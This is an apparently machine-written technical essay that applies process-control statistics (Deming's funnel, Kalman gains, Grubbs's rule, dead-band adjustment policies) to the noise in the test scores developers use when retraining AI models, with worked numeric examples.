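# Noise in evaluation and reward signals during iterative tuning of AI systems

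## How correcting a noisy reading adds variance: control theory

A developer who tests a model, changes it in response to the score and tests it again is running a feedback loop. Factories ran such loops long before anyone trained a language model, and their engineers and statisticians worked out what happens when each measurement includes noise, the part that would change if someone repeated the measurement. Their best-known demonstration uses a marble, a funnel and a sheet of paper.

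### The funnel experiment

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught managers about quality control, made the funnel experiment famous. Georgantzas and Orsini report in *Tampering Dynamics* that he credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson, director of statistical methods at the Nashua Corporation. A stand holds a funnel above a target drawn on paper. An operator drops a marble through the funnel, marks where it stops, and repeats. Friction and rolling scatter the marble around the point below the funnel, so it often misses the target even when the aim is perfect. The operator may move the funnel between drops, and Deming compared four rules for doing so.

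- Rule 1: leave the funnel over the target.
- Rule 2: move the funnel from where it stands by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction.
- Rule 3: make the same compensation, but starting from the target. If the marble stopped three inches east of the target, put the funnel three inches west of the target.
- Rule 4: put the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped.

Rule 2 seems conscientious because the operator corrects for every miss immediately and in full. *The Funnel Experiment*, a course page for management students, reproduces Deming's illustration, which applies all four rules to the same 15 random scatters along a line. The two middle columns below come from his figures, with the root mean square as the typical miss. The last column gives the theoretical results, where σ² is the variance in where a marble lands when dropped from a fixed funnel.

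| Rule | Typical miss in Deming's 15 drops | Largest miss | Variance of the marble's position in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 5 | σ² |
| 2 | 4.5 | 10 | 2σ² |
| 3 | 9.2 | 16 | grows by σ² with every drop; the marble swings from side to side |
| 4 | 4.2 | 7 | grows by σ² with every drop; the marble wanders away |

Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* gives the same variances for Rules 1 and 2 and describes the other two as unstable. Rule 3 moves the funnel to the mirror image of the marble's last resting place across the target, and Rule 4 moves it to the resting place itself, so each drop adds a new random error to those of all the earlier drops. Fifteen drops are too few to show much of this for Rule 4, whose typical miss is still smaller than Rule 2's, but from the fourth drop onward every Rule 4 marble in Deming's table lies on the same side of the target.

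Deming called moving the funnel "tampering". AI papers often use that word for deliberate interference, so "over-adjustment", meaning correcting more of a reading than its reliability warrants, is a safer term. The course page quotes Deming's claim in *Out of the Crisis* that anyone who adjusts a stable process to make up for one bad result, or one unusually good one, will get output "worse than if he had left the process alone". The Deming Institute lists adjusting a process whenever a result falls outside its requirements as an everyday form of this mistake. A developer who retrains a model because a single test score fell below the required threshold is doing something very similar.

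Deming's claim depends on the process being stable. Walter Shewhart, who sketched the first modern control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1924, distinguished variation that is built into a process from variation with a particular cause, such as a machine that has started to turn out defects. A stable process has only the built-in kind, and the limits on a control chart help an operator judge whether a new reading is unusual. An operator can make two mistakes, treating noise as a change or treating a change as noise. The funnel can demonstrate only the first, because nothing in the apparatus changes unless somebody moves it.

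### Correcting part of a reading

Few people correct the whole of every miss, and the arithmetic extends to those who correct some of it. Let u be the true distance between the setting and the target. The reading is u + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn afresh in each round of measuring and adjusting. The operator removes a fraction G of the reading. Engineers call G the gain of the loop. The next setting is

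u′ = u − G(u + ε) = (1 − G)u − Gε.

The correction shrinks the setting's real error from u to (1 − G)u. It also adds the term −Gε, because the operator cannot tell noise from real error, so a share G of the noise becomes part of the setting.

The variance of the setting follows directly. Since u and ε are independent, a variance of V before the adjustment becomes (1 − G)²V + G²σ² after it. After enough rounds the variance settles at the value that reproduces itself, which means V·G(2 − G) = G²σ², or

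V = Gσ²/(2 − G).

Each marble adds its own scatter to the funnel's position, so the variance of the marble's landing point is V + σ² = 2σ²/(2 − G).

Rule 2 corresponds to a gain of 1, for which the formula gives double the variance. With full correction, the funnel always stands at minus the last scatter, so each marble lands at its own scatter minus the previous one. In Deming's numbers, a scatter of +5 on the fifth drop is followed by −5 on the sixth, so under Rule 2 the sixth marble lands 10 units from the target. Correcting half of each miss raises the variance by a third, and correcting a fifth raises it by a ninth. At a gain of 2 or more, the variance never settles, because each correction overshoots by at least the size of the error it is meant to correct.

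The result is harsher for a model test than for the funnel, because test noise affects only the reading. In the funnel the noise is in the product, so the marble really does land off target, even under Rule 1. When the same model takes the same test twice, the score changes although the model has not. Users therefore get u alone, with variance Gσ²/(2 − G). A model exactly on target has zero variance as long as nobody adjusts it, and full correction raises that variance to σ².

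Suppose the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and a model starts with no error. If the developer corrects for the full deviation in each reading, the model will typically be off by 1.5 points, in a direction that depends on the noise in the last test. Correcting for a fifth of each deviation leaves it typically off by half a point. The developer sees only the scores, not these errors. Under full correction, the scores have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 1.5 for an untouched model. Without an untouched model's scores for comparison, the developer could naturally take the wider swings as a reason to correct more.

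### The best gain when the model drifts

The analysis so far favours a gain of zero because it assumes that the setting moves only when the operator moves it. Now suppose the true error also changes by itself between rounds, by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. This happens in a factory when the raw material varies, and in a deployed model when users change what they ask or another team alters a component the model depends on. If nobody corrects the error, it follows a random walk and its variance grows by q every round without limit.

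With drift, the variance that reproduces itself from round to round satisfies V = (1 − G)²V + G²σ² + q, which gives

V = (G²σ² + q)/(G(2 − G)).

This is the variance of the true error at the moment of the next test, after one adjustment and one round's drift. A tiny gain makes the part with q very large and a big gain does the same to the part with σ², so the best gain lies somewhere between. Only the ratio of drift to noise matters for finding it. Write r = q/σ², set the derivative with respect to G to zero, and the result is

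G² + rG − r = 0, whose positive root is G = (√(r² + 4r) − r)/2.

If the noise is again 1.5 points and r is 0.05, which corresponds to a drift of about a third of a point per round, the square root is exactly 0.45 and the best gain is 0.2. The table gives the typical error (the standard deviation of u) for several gains, with and without this drift. Its last column shows the correlation between successive readings with drift.

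| Gain | Typical error without drift (points) | Typical error with drift (points) | Correlation between successive readings, with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | grows without limit | – |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 1.10 | +0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.84 | +0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.54 | −0.49 |
| 1.5 | 2.60 | 2.63 | −0.75 |

Full correction leaves about twice the error of the best gain, and at first it is also worse than doing nothing. If a model starts on target and nobody adjusts it, its typical error stays within 1.54 points for 21 rounds, so a developer who ignored every score for 20 rounds would have had a better model throughout than one who corrected fully. After that, drift makes the unadjusted model the worse of the two, and it stays worse.

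Halving the best gain to 0.1 or doubling it to 0.4 raises the error by only about a tenth of a point, so a rough estimate of r is enough. The best gain is always below 1, which would be full correction, if the reading contains any noise. It is 0.62 when drift and noise have equal variances and 0.92 when the drift variance is ten times the noise variance.

Averaging four independent runs of the test cuts σ² to a quarter, which raises r to 0.2 and the best gain to 0.36. The remaining error falls from 0.75 to 0.56 points. This improvement is modest for four times the testing because part of the error comes from drift since the last adjustment, which averaging cannot remove.

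The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy readings, gives the same gain by a different derivation. It maintains a variance P, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the quantity, and gives each new reading a weight of P/(P + σ²). In the example, P settles at 0.25σ², so the weight is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The more precisely the developer already knows where the model stands, the less a new score should count. *System Identification* (2005) treats a random walk as the typical model of how a system's true parameters change and uses the Kalman filter to compute the optimal gain under that assumption. The calculation requires both variances. The developer has to estimate σ² by testing a frozen model repeatedly, and q is harder to obtain.

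The last column of the table offers a partial solution to this problem. At the best gain, successive readings are uncorrelated, because the loop has already used any information the last score gave about the next. If high scores tend to be followed by low ones, the corrections are too large, and if scores stay on one side of the target for several rounds in a row, the corrections are too small. With no drift, the correlation is exactly −G/2. Estimating the correlation precisely takes many rounds. Twenty-five readings give it only to within about 0.2 either way, which is enough to detect full correction but not to distinguish a gain of 0.2 from one of 0.3.

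### MacGregor's reply to Deming

Deming's advice to leave a stable process alone irritated engineers whose job was to adjust processes. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, MacGregor (1990) accepted that active control raises the variance of the output in certain situations, but argued that these do not often occur in the continuous process industries, where engineers had used such control with excellent results for decades. According to Georgantzas and Orsini, he used the funnel experiment to support this, comparing control with no control when the process mean drifts.

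In the terms above, the two men were arguing about q. If q is zero and the process starts on target, the best gain is zero and Deming is right about every form of correction. If q is above zero, an uncorrected process eventually does worse than one corrected with any constant gain between 0 and 2, including full correction. We cannot learn from the formula whether q is zero for a given process. Kramer and Box (1992) treated the dispute in a similar way in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, using simple examples to show that the best scheme depends on the kind of disturbance, how the process responds over time, and costs.

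George Box went further in a 1996 book with Alberto Luceño. According to *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* (2013), they argued that processes designed by people drift off target if left alone, that the inputs that disturb them also drift, and that removing these drifts is often technically or economically impossible. They preferred the integrated moving average model, which includes a random walk observed with independent noise. On this view, the funnel is a useful special case but a poor general guide, which seems fair. However, their claim about drift concerns factories, and the rate of drift relative to the noise still has to be estimated from data.

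MacGregor was not hostile to Deming's wider programme. In 1988 he had written that control strategies might count as "bandaids that hide things that should be improved at the process level". Wheeler (2023) continued a version of this dispute in *Can We Adjust Our Way to Quality?*, objecting to using control charts to steer a process because doing so turns a broad way of studying the process into an adjustment algorithm that happens to use statistics.

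### The General Electric polymer study

Some of the best-documented evidence for MacGregor's side comes from a General Electric plant. *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes a process there that made a polymer resin in five batch reactors. The plant measured quality by the resin's viscosity, which had a target of 100 in coded units, and operators adjusted it by changing the dose of catalyst, normally 50 coded gallons. Each reactor kept some material from the previous batch, and the plant recycled its solvents, so successive batches resembled one another and the viscosity wandered. Skilled operators had traditionally set the dose by judgment, but more recently they had followed a control chart, adding or removing one gallon whenever it signalled.

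The researchers collected data on about 450 batches in May and June 1988 and modelled a batch's deviation from target as the sum of a catalyst effect, a wandering part and independent noise. In the wandering part, each batch kept about 86% of the previous deviation and received a new random shock with a standard deviation of 2.3 units. The independent noise had a standard deviation of 1.2 units, and a separate study of the laboratory's measurement error gave the same figure. Nearly all the independent noise was therefore in the reading, as it is with a model test. The variance of the shocks was more than three and a half times that of the noise, compared with a twentieth in the worked example above.

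Their control rule set the next dose's deviation from 50 gallons to 0.8 times the last dose's deviation minus 0.4 times the last deviation in viscosity. They estimated that a gallon raised viscosity by about 1.5 units, so changing the dose by 0.4 gallons for each unit of deviation offsets roughly 60% of it. The factor of 0.8 makes old corrections fade, because the wandering part of this process, unlike a random walk, tends to return to its average by itself. The researchers derived the rule by making a forecast of the next batch's deviation that already accounted for noise, then choosing the dose that would cancel the whole forecast. When the laboratory was late with a result, they forecast from the batch before.

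The errors below are root mean squares, in viscosity units.

| Data | Dose held constant (calculated) | What the plant recorded | Control rule with no laboratory delays (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, 106 batches | 6.00 | 4.15, operators in charge | 2.96 |
| 1989, 213 batches | 8.62 | 3.48, control rule in charge | 3.37 |

The operators had not been tampering in Deming's sense. Their adjustments removed about 30% of the error that a constant dose would have left, and in theory the rule would have removed nearly 30% of what remained. The comparison with a constant dose is uncertain because nobody ran the plant that way. Vander Wiel and colleagues reconstructed those figures by assuming that a gallon has an effect of 1.5 units, although they had estimated about 1.1 from their first data set. The recorded errors, which do not depend on that assumption, fell by 16%, from 4.15 to 3.48,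 while the underlying process seems to have become more variable.

The paper's main result is larger, a 35% reduction in the standard deviation of viscosity after the plant installed both the rule and a monitoring chart. That figure also includes the effects of other engineering work done in the same period. The researchers first tried the rule on one reactor, but management liked the results so much that it asked for the rule on all of them, so there was no lasting comparison group.

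The team added the monitoring chart because the control rule offsets only about three quarters of a sudden, permanent shift, and a rule that removed the whole shift would have added variance whenever no shift occurred. It was a cumulative-sum chart, on which small deviations in the same direction add up until they cross a limit. Its signals led the team to a faulty catalyst valve and, more often, to problems with heat transfer, which engineers repaired at the source, as Deming would have advised. The plant's old rule of thumb was that a gallon of catalyst changed viscosity by 0.75 units. If the true figure was about 1.1, an operator who used the rule to correct a deviation exactly would have overcorrected by nearly 50%. A developer who does not know how strongly a change in training will move a score also risks overcorrecting.

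Vander Wiel and colleagues limited their own result, writing that automatic control is ineffective and can do harm when a process's successive readings are independent. For control to succeed, they wrote, past data must predict future performance and the adjustment must have a predictable effect.

### A fixed offset: Grubbs's rule

In 1954 Frank Grubbs also analysed the case of a machine that has an unknown constant offset d after setup and does not drift. Every measurement is noisy. Leaving the machine alone preserves the offset, while correcting the full measured error every time adds measurement noise to the setting. Grubbs proposed correcting all of the first measured error, half of the second, a third of the third, and 1/n of the nth.

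The first reading is d + ε₁, and removing all of it eliminates the offset but leaves an error of −ε₁. The second reading is −ε₁ + ε₂, and removing half of it leaves −(ε₁ + ε₂)/2. Removing a third of the third reading leaves −(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃)/3. After n readings, the error is minus the average of n independent noises, so its variance is σ²/n. The operator would get the same final error by measuring an untouched machine n times and then correcting it once, but with this method the machine has been close to target since the first correction.

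Trietsch (1998), in *The Harmonic Rule for Process Setup Adjustment with Quadratic Loss*, notes that Grubbs proved his rule minimises the expected squared error at every step, not only at the end. *Small sample performance of some statistical setup adjustment methods* (2003) examined short production runs and found that both Grubbs's rule and a simple integral controller, which corrects a constant fraction of the measured error each time, were robust in a variety of circumstances. It assumed that the process does not shift again after setup. Alongside the four rules of the funnel experiment, Deming credited Grubbs with the best way to converge on the target, so his objection to adjusting a stable process already had an exception for one that starts off target.

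The Kalman weight P/(P + σ²) explains the fractions. An operator with no idea of the offset starts with an infinite P, so the first weight is 1. After the first reading, P equals σ² and the weight is 1/2. After the second, P is σ²/2 and the weight is 1/3. *A unifying view of some process adjustment methods* (2003) showed that a single formulation based on the Kalman filter covers Grubbs's rule and several others. An operator who has some idea of the offset beforehand should start with a smaller correction. If the offset's likely size has variance P₀, the nth correction should be 1/(n + σ²/P₀) of the reading. For example, if a developer expects a new model's offset to be about as large as the noise in one score, P₀ is about σ² and the first correction should be about half the reading.

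With noise of 1.5 points and no drift, Grubbs's rule reduces the typical error to half a point after nine readings, and further readings reduce it more. A constant gain of 0.2 also leaves half a point but never gets lower. If the model drifts, the constant gain eventually does better, because the corrections under Grubbs's rule shrink towards zero while the drift does not. With the drift of the earlier example, the typical error under Grubbs's rule falls to about 0.8 points after eight readings and then climbs, and after about sixty rounds it is as large as under full correction. Whether to keep shrinking the corrections after a string of consistent scores therefore depends on whether anything has changed in the meantime, and a team that changes its training data every month can hardly rely on Grubbs's 1/n schedule.

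### Step sizes in learning algorithms

Three years before Grubbs published, two mathematicians had solved a more general problem. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experiment whose average response M(x) rises with the level x in some unknown way. The experimenter wants the level at which the average response equals a chosen value α, but can only try levels and observe noisy responses. Their procedure moves from one level to the next by

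xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(α − yₙ),

where yₙ is the response at level xₙ and the step sizes aₙ are positive numbers fixed in advance. Let the response be the setting's own error plus noise, choose α = 0 and aₙ = 1/n, and this is Grubbs's rule.

Robbins and Monro proved that the procedure converges on the right level under two conditions on the steps. The steps must add up to infinity, or the search could stop short of a distant target. Their squares must have a finite sum, which limits the total noise that the steps carry into the setting. The choice 1/n satisfies both, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to π²/6. The proof also needs bounded responses, and Robbins and Monro did not claim that the method was efficient. The method is attractive because the experimenter need not know the shape of M. Their main application was finding the level at which a given share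 of trials succeeds, when each trial reveals only success or failure. They allowed several trials at one level before each move, using the average response in place of a single one.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, belongs to this family. *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms (Including Stochastic Gradient Descent)* (2007) describes the family as procedures that solve an equation or minimise a function observed through noise. The algorithm uses a random batch of examples to estimate which direction the weights should move, then moves them by that estimate times a step size, the learning rate. In the simplest case, with one weight u and loss u²/2, the estimate is u + ε and the update is u − G(u + ε). This is the funnel equation, with the learning rate as the gain G.

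A constant step size violates the second condition because the squared steps add up to infinity, so the weight never settles. Its variance stays at Gσ²/(2 − G), or roughly Gσ²/2 for a small step, and training for longer does not lower this noise floor. Halving the step halves the floor but slows learning. At G = 0.2, halving an initial error takes about three updates, and at G = 0.1 it takes between six and seven. A schedule of shrinking steps removes the floor, but the weight then responds less and less to anything that changes later in training.

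Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976), in *Stationary and nonstationary learning characteristics of the LMS adaptive filter*, worked out the compromise for a filter that keeps adjusting its weights to match its output to a desired signal. When the best weights stay fixed, faster adaptation only adds noise to the filter's weights. When the best weights change, the filter also lags behind them, and the lag grows as adaptation slows. The total error is the sum of the errors from noise and lag, and it is smallest at the speed that makes the two equal.

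The drift formula also divides into a noise part, Gσ²/(2 − G), and a lag part, q/(G(2 − G)). The two are equal when G = √r, which is 0.22 for r = 0.05. This is slightly above the exact optimum of 0.2 because Widrow's balance is an approximation for slow adaptation. At a gain of 0.2, noise contributes 0.25 and lag 0.31 to a total of 0.56 squared points. Doubling the gain to 0.4 would cut the lag part to 0.18 but raise the noise part to 0.56, equal to the previous total.

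## When an adjustment has a cost or an error of its own: control theory

The gains worked out so far rest on the assumption that a correction takes no resources and moves the setting by exactly the intended amount. Retraining a model takes computing time and a fresh set of tests, and two runs on the same data produce different models if they use different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. Both complications give a developer reason to leave small deviations alone, even when they are real.

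### The machine-tool problem

In 1963, George Box and Gwilym Jenkins analysed the cost of adjusting a process. They contrasted a chemical process, where the main expense is running off target, with a machine tool, where each adjustment has a large cost that is the same however far the operator moves the tool (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019, *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*).

In Box and Jenkins's model, every adjustment costs a fixed amount C, and a deviation of u from the target costs a·u² per round. The process drifts as before, with variance q per round, and the readings are noisy. They showed that the following policy minimizes the long-run average cost. After each reading, the operator forecasts the next deviation, assuming no adjustment. If the forecast is within a distance L of the target, a range called the dead band, the operator does nothing. Otherwise, the operator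 removes the whole forecast deviation, which resets the forecast to zero.

Waiting is worthwhile while the deviation is small, because the cost of a deviation rises with its square. A deviation of half a point costs a/4 in each round and one of two points costs 4a, but removing either costs C. Drift may also reverse a small deviation without an adjustment. Once the operator decides to adjust, there is no reason to leave part of the forecast deviation in place, since removing all of it costs no more.

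### How wide the band should be

Between adjustments the forecast follows a random walk, and with the Kalman weight its steps also have variance q. If the steps are small compared with L, the walk ends almost exactly at L or −L. Its squared distance from zero grows by q per round on average and equals L² at the end, so adjustments are L²/q rounds apart on average.

Every walk starts at zero and ends at −L or L, so the time it spends at each position falls linearly, on average, from a peak at zero to nothing at the edges. A triangular distribution between −L and L has variance L²/6, which is the mean squared deviation that waiting adds. *Optimization of Calibration Interval and Adjustment Limit of Measurement Device* (Shirono, Tanaka and colleagues, 2012) gives the same result for drifting measuring instruments. An older rule in Genichi Taguchi's tradition of quality engineering gives L²/3,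 based on the assumption that the deviation is equally likely to be anywhere in the band.

The average cost per round is then

aL²/6 + Cq/L².

Setting the derivative to zero gives L⁴ = 6Cq/a, or

L = (6Cq/a)^(1/4).

At this width the two terms are equal, so adjusting costs the developer as much as the deviations that waiting allows. Taguchi's assumption replaces the 6 with a 3.

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse 10% of borderline requests and tests it on 400 of them. If the answers are independent, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 points, the same noise as in the earlier examples. The drift is also the same, about a third of a point per round, so q = 0.1125. Suppose also that C/a is 9 squared points, which means one retraining run costs as much as one round spent 3 points off target. The formula gives L = (6 × 9 × 0.1125)^(1/4), or about 1.6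 points, so the developer would adjust the model about every 22 rounds.

The table compares this policy with others. Costs are in squared points per round and exclude the 0.56 that comes from uncertainty about the model's true position, which is the same for every policy.

| Policy | Rounds between adjustments | Cost of added deviation | Cost of adjusting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust every round | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
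| Adjust on a fixed schedule | 13 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.42 |
| Dead band of 1.6 points | 22 on average | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Never adjust | – | grows without limit | 0 | grows without limit |

The 13-round schedule is the best fixed one. Over T rounds the variance of the forecast climbs from zero to qT, so it averages qT/2, and the cost is lowest when T = √(2C/(aq)). In this approximation the best fixed schedule has √3 times the cost of the best dead band, whatever C, a and q are. A team that retrains every quarter regardless of its scores does some runs it does not need and starts others too late.

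The developer compares the limit with a forecast that already discounts noise. In this example, each new forecast is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest reading. If the forecast starts at zero and four scores after a retraining run are 3, 2, 3 and 4 points too high, the forecast rises to 0.6, 0.9, 1.3 and then 1.8. The developer retrains after the fourth score and tries to remove 1.8 points, not 4. With the same starting forecast, a single score would have to miss the target by nearly 8 points to justify retraining.

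A rough estimate of C is enough, because a twofold error in it changes L by 19% and raises the total of 0.82 by only about 6%.

### Why a dead band is not a control chart

Del Castillo and Göb remark that the policy resembles a Shewhart control chart of the forecasts, but the limits are calculated differently. A control chart's limits show how far the plotted value would usually stray if nothing had changed. If the test noise is 1.5 points and the model is stable, the three-standard-deviation limits for this weighted forecast are 1.5 points from the center line. The dead band of 1.6 points is close to that by coincidence. If retraining cost one-sixteenth as much, the dead band would shrink to 0.8 points and the chart's limits would not change.

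Control charts and dead bands also call for different responses when a limit is crossed. Engineers respond to a control-chart signal by looking for a cause. An operator using a dead band already assumes that the process drifts, and a crossing means only that a correction is now worth making. Kacker and Zhang, in *On-Line Process Control*, share Box's view that processes usually drift, and conclude that control-chart methods are inappropriate for adjusting them. A chart can still be useful alongside an adjustment rule, as it was at General Electric.

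### What the approximation omits

The formula assumes that the forecast is exactly at the limit when the developer adjusts. In practice, the developer sees the forecast only once per round, and by then it has usually passed the limit. Del Castillo and Göb show that the average interval is exactly the average squared forecast at the moment of adjustment, divided by the variance of the forecast's steps. The overshoot therefore lengthens the interval. For a random walk with normally distributed steps, the overshoot averages about 0.58 of a step, or 0.2 points here. With a limit of 1.6 points, the developer would adjust about every 28 rounds. Lowering the limit to about 1.4 points restores the best interval of 22 rounds.

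This correction grows when checks are rare. In a manufacturing example that Shirono and colleagues took from Taguchi's handbook, the formula for continuous checking gives a limit of about 4.5 micrometres. When they included a cost for each check, their numerical calculation gave a limit of 2.9 micrometres, with a check every 292 items.

The formula also leaves out the cost of testing. *Process Control From An Economic Point of View* (Kramer, 1990) treats the costs of monitoring, adjusting and being off target together, so the operator has to choose how often to check as well as when to adjust. *Optimization of checking interval and adjustment limit for random-walking process* (Shirono, Tanaka and colleagues, 2013) compares delays of 1 and 50 items between a check and the resulting adjustment. The longer delay raised the cost by nearly 6% and lowered the best limit by about 4%, which means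 that an operator who has to wait for a correction should order it slightly sooner.

A constant bias in the test, meaning an error that repetition does not average away, doesn't change the best limit, as the 2012 calculations show, but it adds its square to the cost whatever the value of L. The formula also assumes that q and σ² are known and that drift has no preferred direction. *Adaptive deadband control of a drifting process with unknown parameters* (2007) relaxes the first assumption by using a Bayesian method to estimate the parameters while the process runs.

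### Short runs and fixed offsets

Box and Jenkins minimised the average cost of a process that runs indefinitely. According to Del Castillo and Göb, Crowder (1992) solved the problem for a fixed number of rounds by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision. Crowder's adjustment limits are close to those of Box and Jenkins early in a long run and widen as the end approaches.

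With one round left, removing a forecast deviation of m saves a·m² once, so in the refusal example m must exceed 3 points for the saving to outweigh the cost of adjusting. With two rounds left, the adjustment saves that amount twice, and the threshold falls to slightly above 2.1 points. A developer who plans to replace a model next month should therefore tolerate deviations that would justify retraining a model that will be in use for another year.

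Grubbs's rule for a fixed offset prescribes a correction, however small, after every reading. In *Process setup adjustment with quadratic loss* (2000), Trietsch extended the rule to include the costs of measuring and adjusting, and found that the operator should space adjustments roughly in a geometric sequence.

A simplified calculation that leaves out measuring costs shows why. After an adjustment based on n readings, the setting has an error variance of σ²/n. If the next adjustment comes at reading ρn, the deviations before it have a cost of (ρn − n)aσ²/n, or (ρ − 1)aσ². This cost depends on the ratio ρ but not on n, so the same ratio is best every time. The ratio with the lowest total cost satisfies ρ ln ρ − ρ + 1 = C/(aσ²). In the refusal example the right-hand side is 4 and ρ is about 5, so after a first correction the developer would adjust again at about the 5th, 25th and 125th readings.

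Trietsch's schedule is fixed in advance. He noted that skipping adjustments that turn out to be small might save more, but left this for further research. *Scheduling methods for the statistical setup adjustment problem* (2003) compared three ways of timing the adjustments and recommended a simple one from inventory control, where a manager similarly chooses between frequent small orders and fewer large ones. Later work that Del Castillo and Göb cite found that a dead band is also optimal for setup errors when each adjustment has a fixed cost.

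### Two scores at once

A retraining run usually changes more than one score. Del Castillo and Göb extended the machine-tool problem to two responses that drift together, with two settings to correct them and a single fixed cost for changing both. The dead band becomes a two-dimensional region, and the operator adjusts the settings when the pair of forecasts falls outside it.

They conjectured that a circle is the best shape but chose a square standing on one corner, which is easier to analyse. Let U₁ and U₂ be the two forecasts, each divided by the standard deviation of its own change per round. The operator adjusts when either U₁ + U₂ or U₁ − U₂ exceeds Λ in absolute value. The rule therefore tolerates a deviation of up to Λ in one response when the other is on target, but only Λ/2 in each when both are equally far off.

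Their example is a machine that polishes semiconductor wafers. The settings are the downward force and the table speed, and the responses are the removal rate of material and the unevenness of the surface. They assumed that each adjustment costs $1,000 and each squared unit of deviation costs 10 cents. The best Λ was 2.78, with about 24 adjustments per 100 wafers. These figures come from a simulated process, a modified version of a model fitted to real experiments, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence of savings in a factory.

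Del Castillo and Göb's table of solutions lists the deviation and the average interval between adjustments for a range of limits, so a user can choose an acceptable pair without estimating what deviations or adjustments cost. They credit this idea, for a single response, to Box and Luceño (1997) in *Statistical control by monitoring and feedback adjustment*. The approach would suit developers, who can more easily say how often they are willing to retrain than what a point of refusal error costs.

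However, the method relies on the operator having two settings with known effects and using them to return both forecasts to zero at the same time. A developer may have dozens of scores and no setting that changes one without changing the others.

### When the adjustment itself is random

Jensen and Vardeman (1993) added a random error to Crowder's model, so that each adjustment misses its intended size by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation τ. According to Del Castillo and Göb, Jensen and Vardeman showed that a policy much like a dead band is still best, even when adjusting has no fixed cost.

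The case with one round left illustrates the main idea. Let m be the forecast deviation and P the variance of the forecast's error. If the developer leaves the model alone, the expected squared deviation is m² + P. If the developer retrains to remove m, it is P + τ², where τ² is the variance of the error that retraining adds. Retraining therefore helps only if |m| exceeds τ. Uncertainty about the model's present position adds the same amount to both expressions, so it doesn't affect the choice.

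With τ of 1 point and a forecast deviation of 0.7 points, retraining raises this part of the expected squared error from 0.49 to 1. Aiming to remove only half the deviation would be worse, because it adds the same τ² and leaves half of m uncorrected. A smaller correction, the usual remedy for noisy readings, does not help when the error comes from correcting.

This conclusion holds only if the error does not depend on the size of the change. If the error's standard deviation is a fraction k of the change, the developer should remove a share 1/(1 + k²) of the forecast deviation, and there is no dead band. When k is one half, that share is 80%. The error may scale this way when a developer makes a small, cautious adjustment to an existing model. But retraining with a new seed from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in training) probably produces about the same error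 however small the intended change.

For repeated adjustments with no fixed cost, Shirono and colleagues (2013) also put the best limit at τ, not zero, because adjusting a smaller deviation increases the variance. That argument is based on the variance immediately after the adjustment. If more rounds remain, the developer can replace a bad result by adjusting again, so smaller deviations become worth adjusting. With two rounds left, no drift and accurate readings, the best limit is about 0.87τ.

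A fixed cost and an adjustment error can occur together. Shirono and colleagues (2012) derived the approximation

L² = √(6Cq/a) + τ²,

and advised numerical calculation if τ is more than a third of the limit. In the refusal example, a τ of half a point raises the limit only from 1.57 to 1.65 points. Their 2013 calculations included an adjustment error about a third as large as the limit, which raised the best limit by 5% and the cost by 4%. They found it interesting that a less precise adjustment calls for looser control.

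After an inexact adjustment, the next reading should also count for more, because the adjustment's error adds τ² to the developer's uncertainty about where the model stands. In the refusal example, with τ of 1 point, the first score after retraining should have a weight of 0.41, about twice the usual 0.2. The weight then falls back over the following rounds unless the developer retrains again.

### Costs and errors in model tuning

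For a model, C includes the computing time for a retraining run, the tests the developer has to repeat, and the expected damage to behaviours that nobody meant to alter, regardless of the size of the intended change. The developer can measure computing and testing directly from the bills. Damage to other behaviours is visible only where tests cover them, and someone must then decide how much refusal error that damage is equivalent to. The figure of 9 squared points used above is an assumption.

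Editing the written instructions that accompany every request takes far fewer resources than training, so the developer can use a narrower band for these edits but still has to test the result.

Variation between seeds is the clearest counterpart of τ. Researchers have measured it by repeating training runs with only the seed changed. A developer can do the same, but has to subtract the variance due to test noise. If the scores of models trained with different seeds have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and repeated tests of one frozen model have a standard deviation of 1.5, then τ is √(1.8² − 1.5²), or about 1 point. Damage to other behaviours that varies from run to run also acts as adjustment error, in the scores for those behaviours. Consistently misjudging how strongly new data will move a score is a different problem, and averaging over seeds does not by itself reveal the right correction.

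Unlike most machine operators, developers can also restore the previous checkpoint if a retraining run turns out badly, or train again with another seed and keep the better model. With accurate tests, this would justify retraining for deviations well below τ. But if τ is 1 point and test noise is 1.5 points, test noise accounts for about 70% of the variance in the score difference between two such models.

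## Choosing the best of many noisy scores: statistics and tuning records

Instead of correcting one setting in proportion to a reading, a developer may train 20 versions of a model with different learning rates, data mixtures or seeds, score each one, and keep the version with the highest score. This procedure has no gain to set too high, but noise still affects the result because the winning version may have been lucky rather than better.

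### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose all 20 versions are equally good and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with σ = 1.5 points. One noise value is below x with probability Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so all 20 are below x with probability Φ(x/σ)²⁰. The largest value averages 1.87σ, or 2.8 points. The winner therefore appears 2.8 points better than the average version, on average, even though it is no better.

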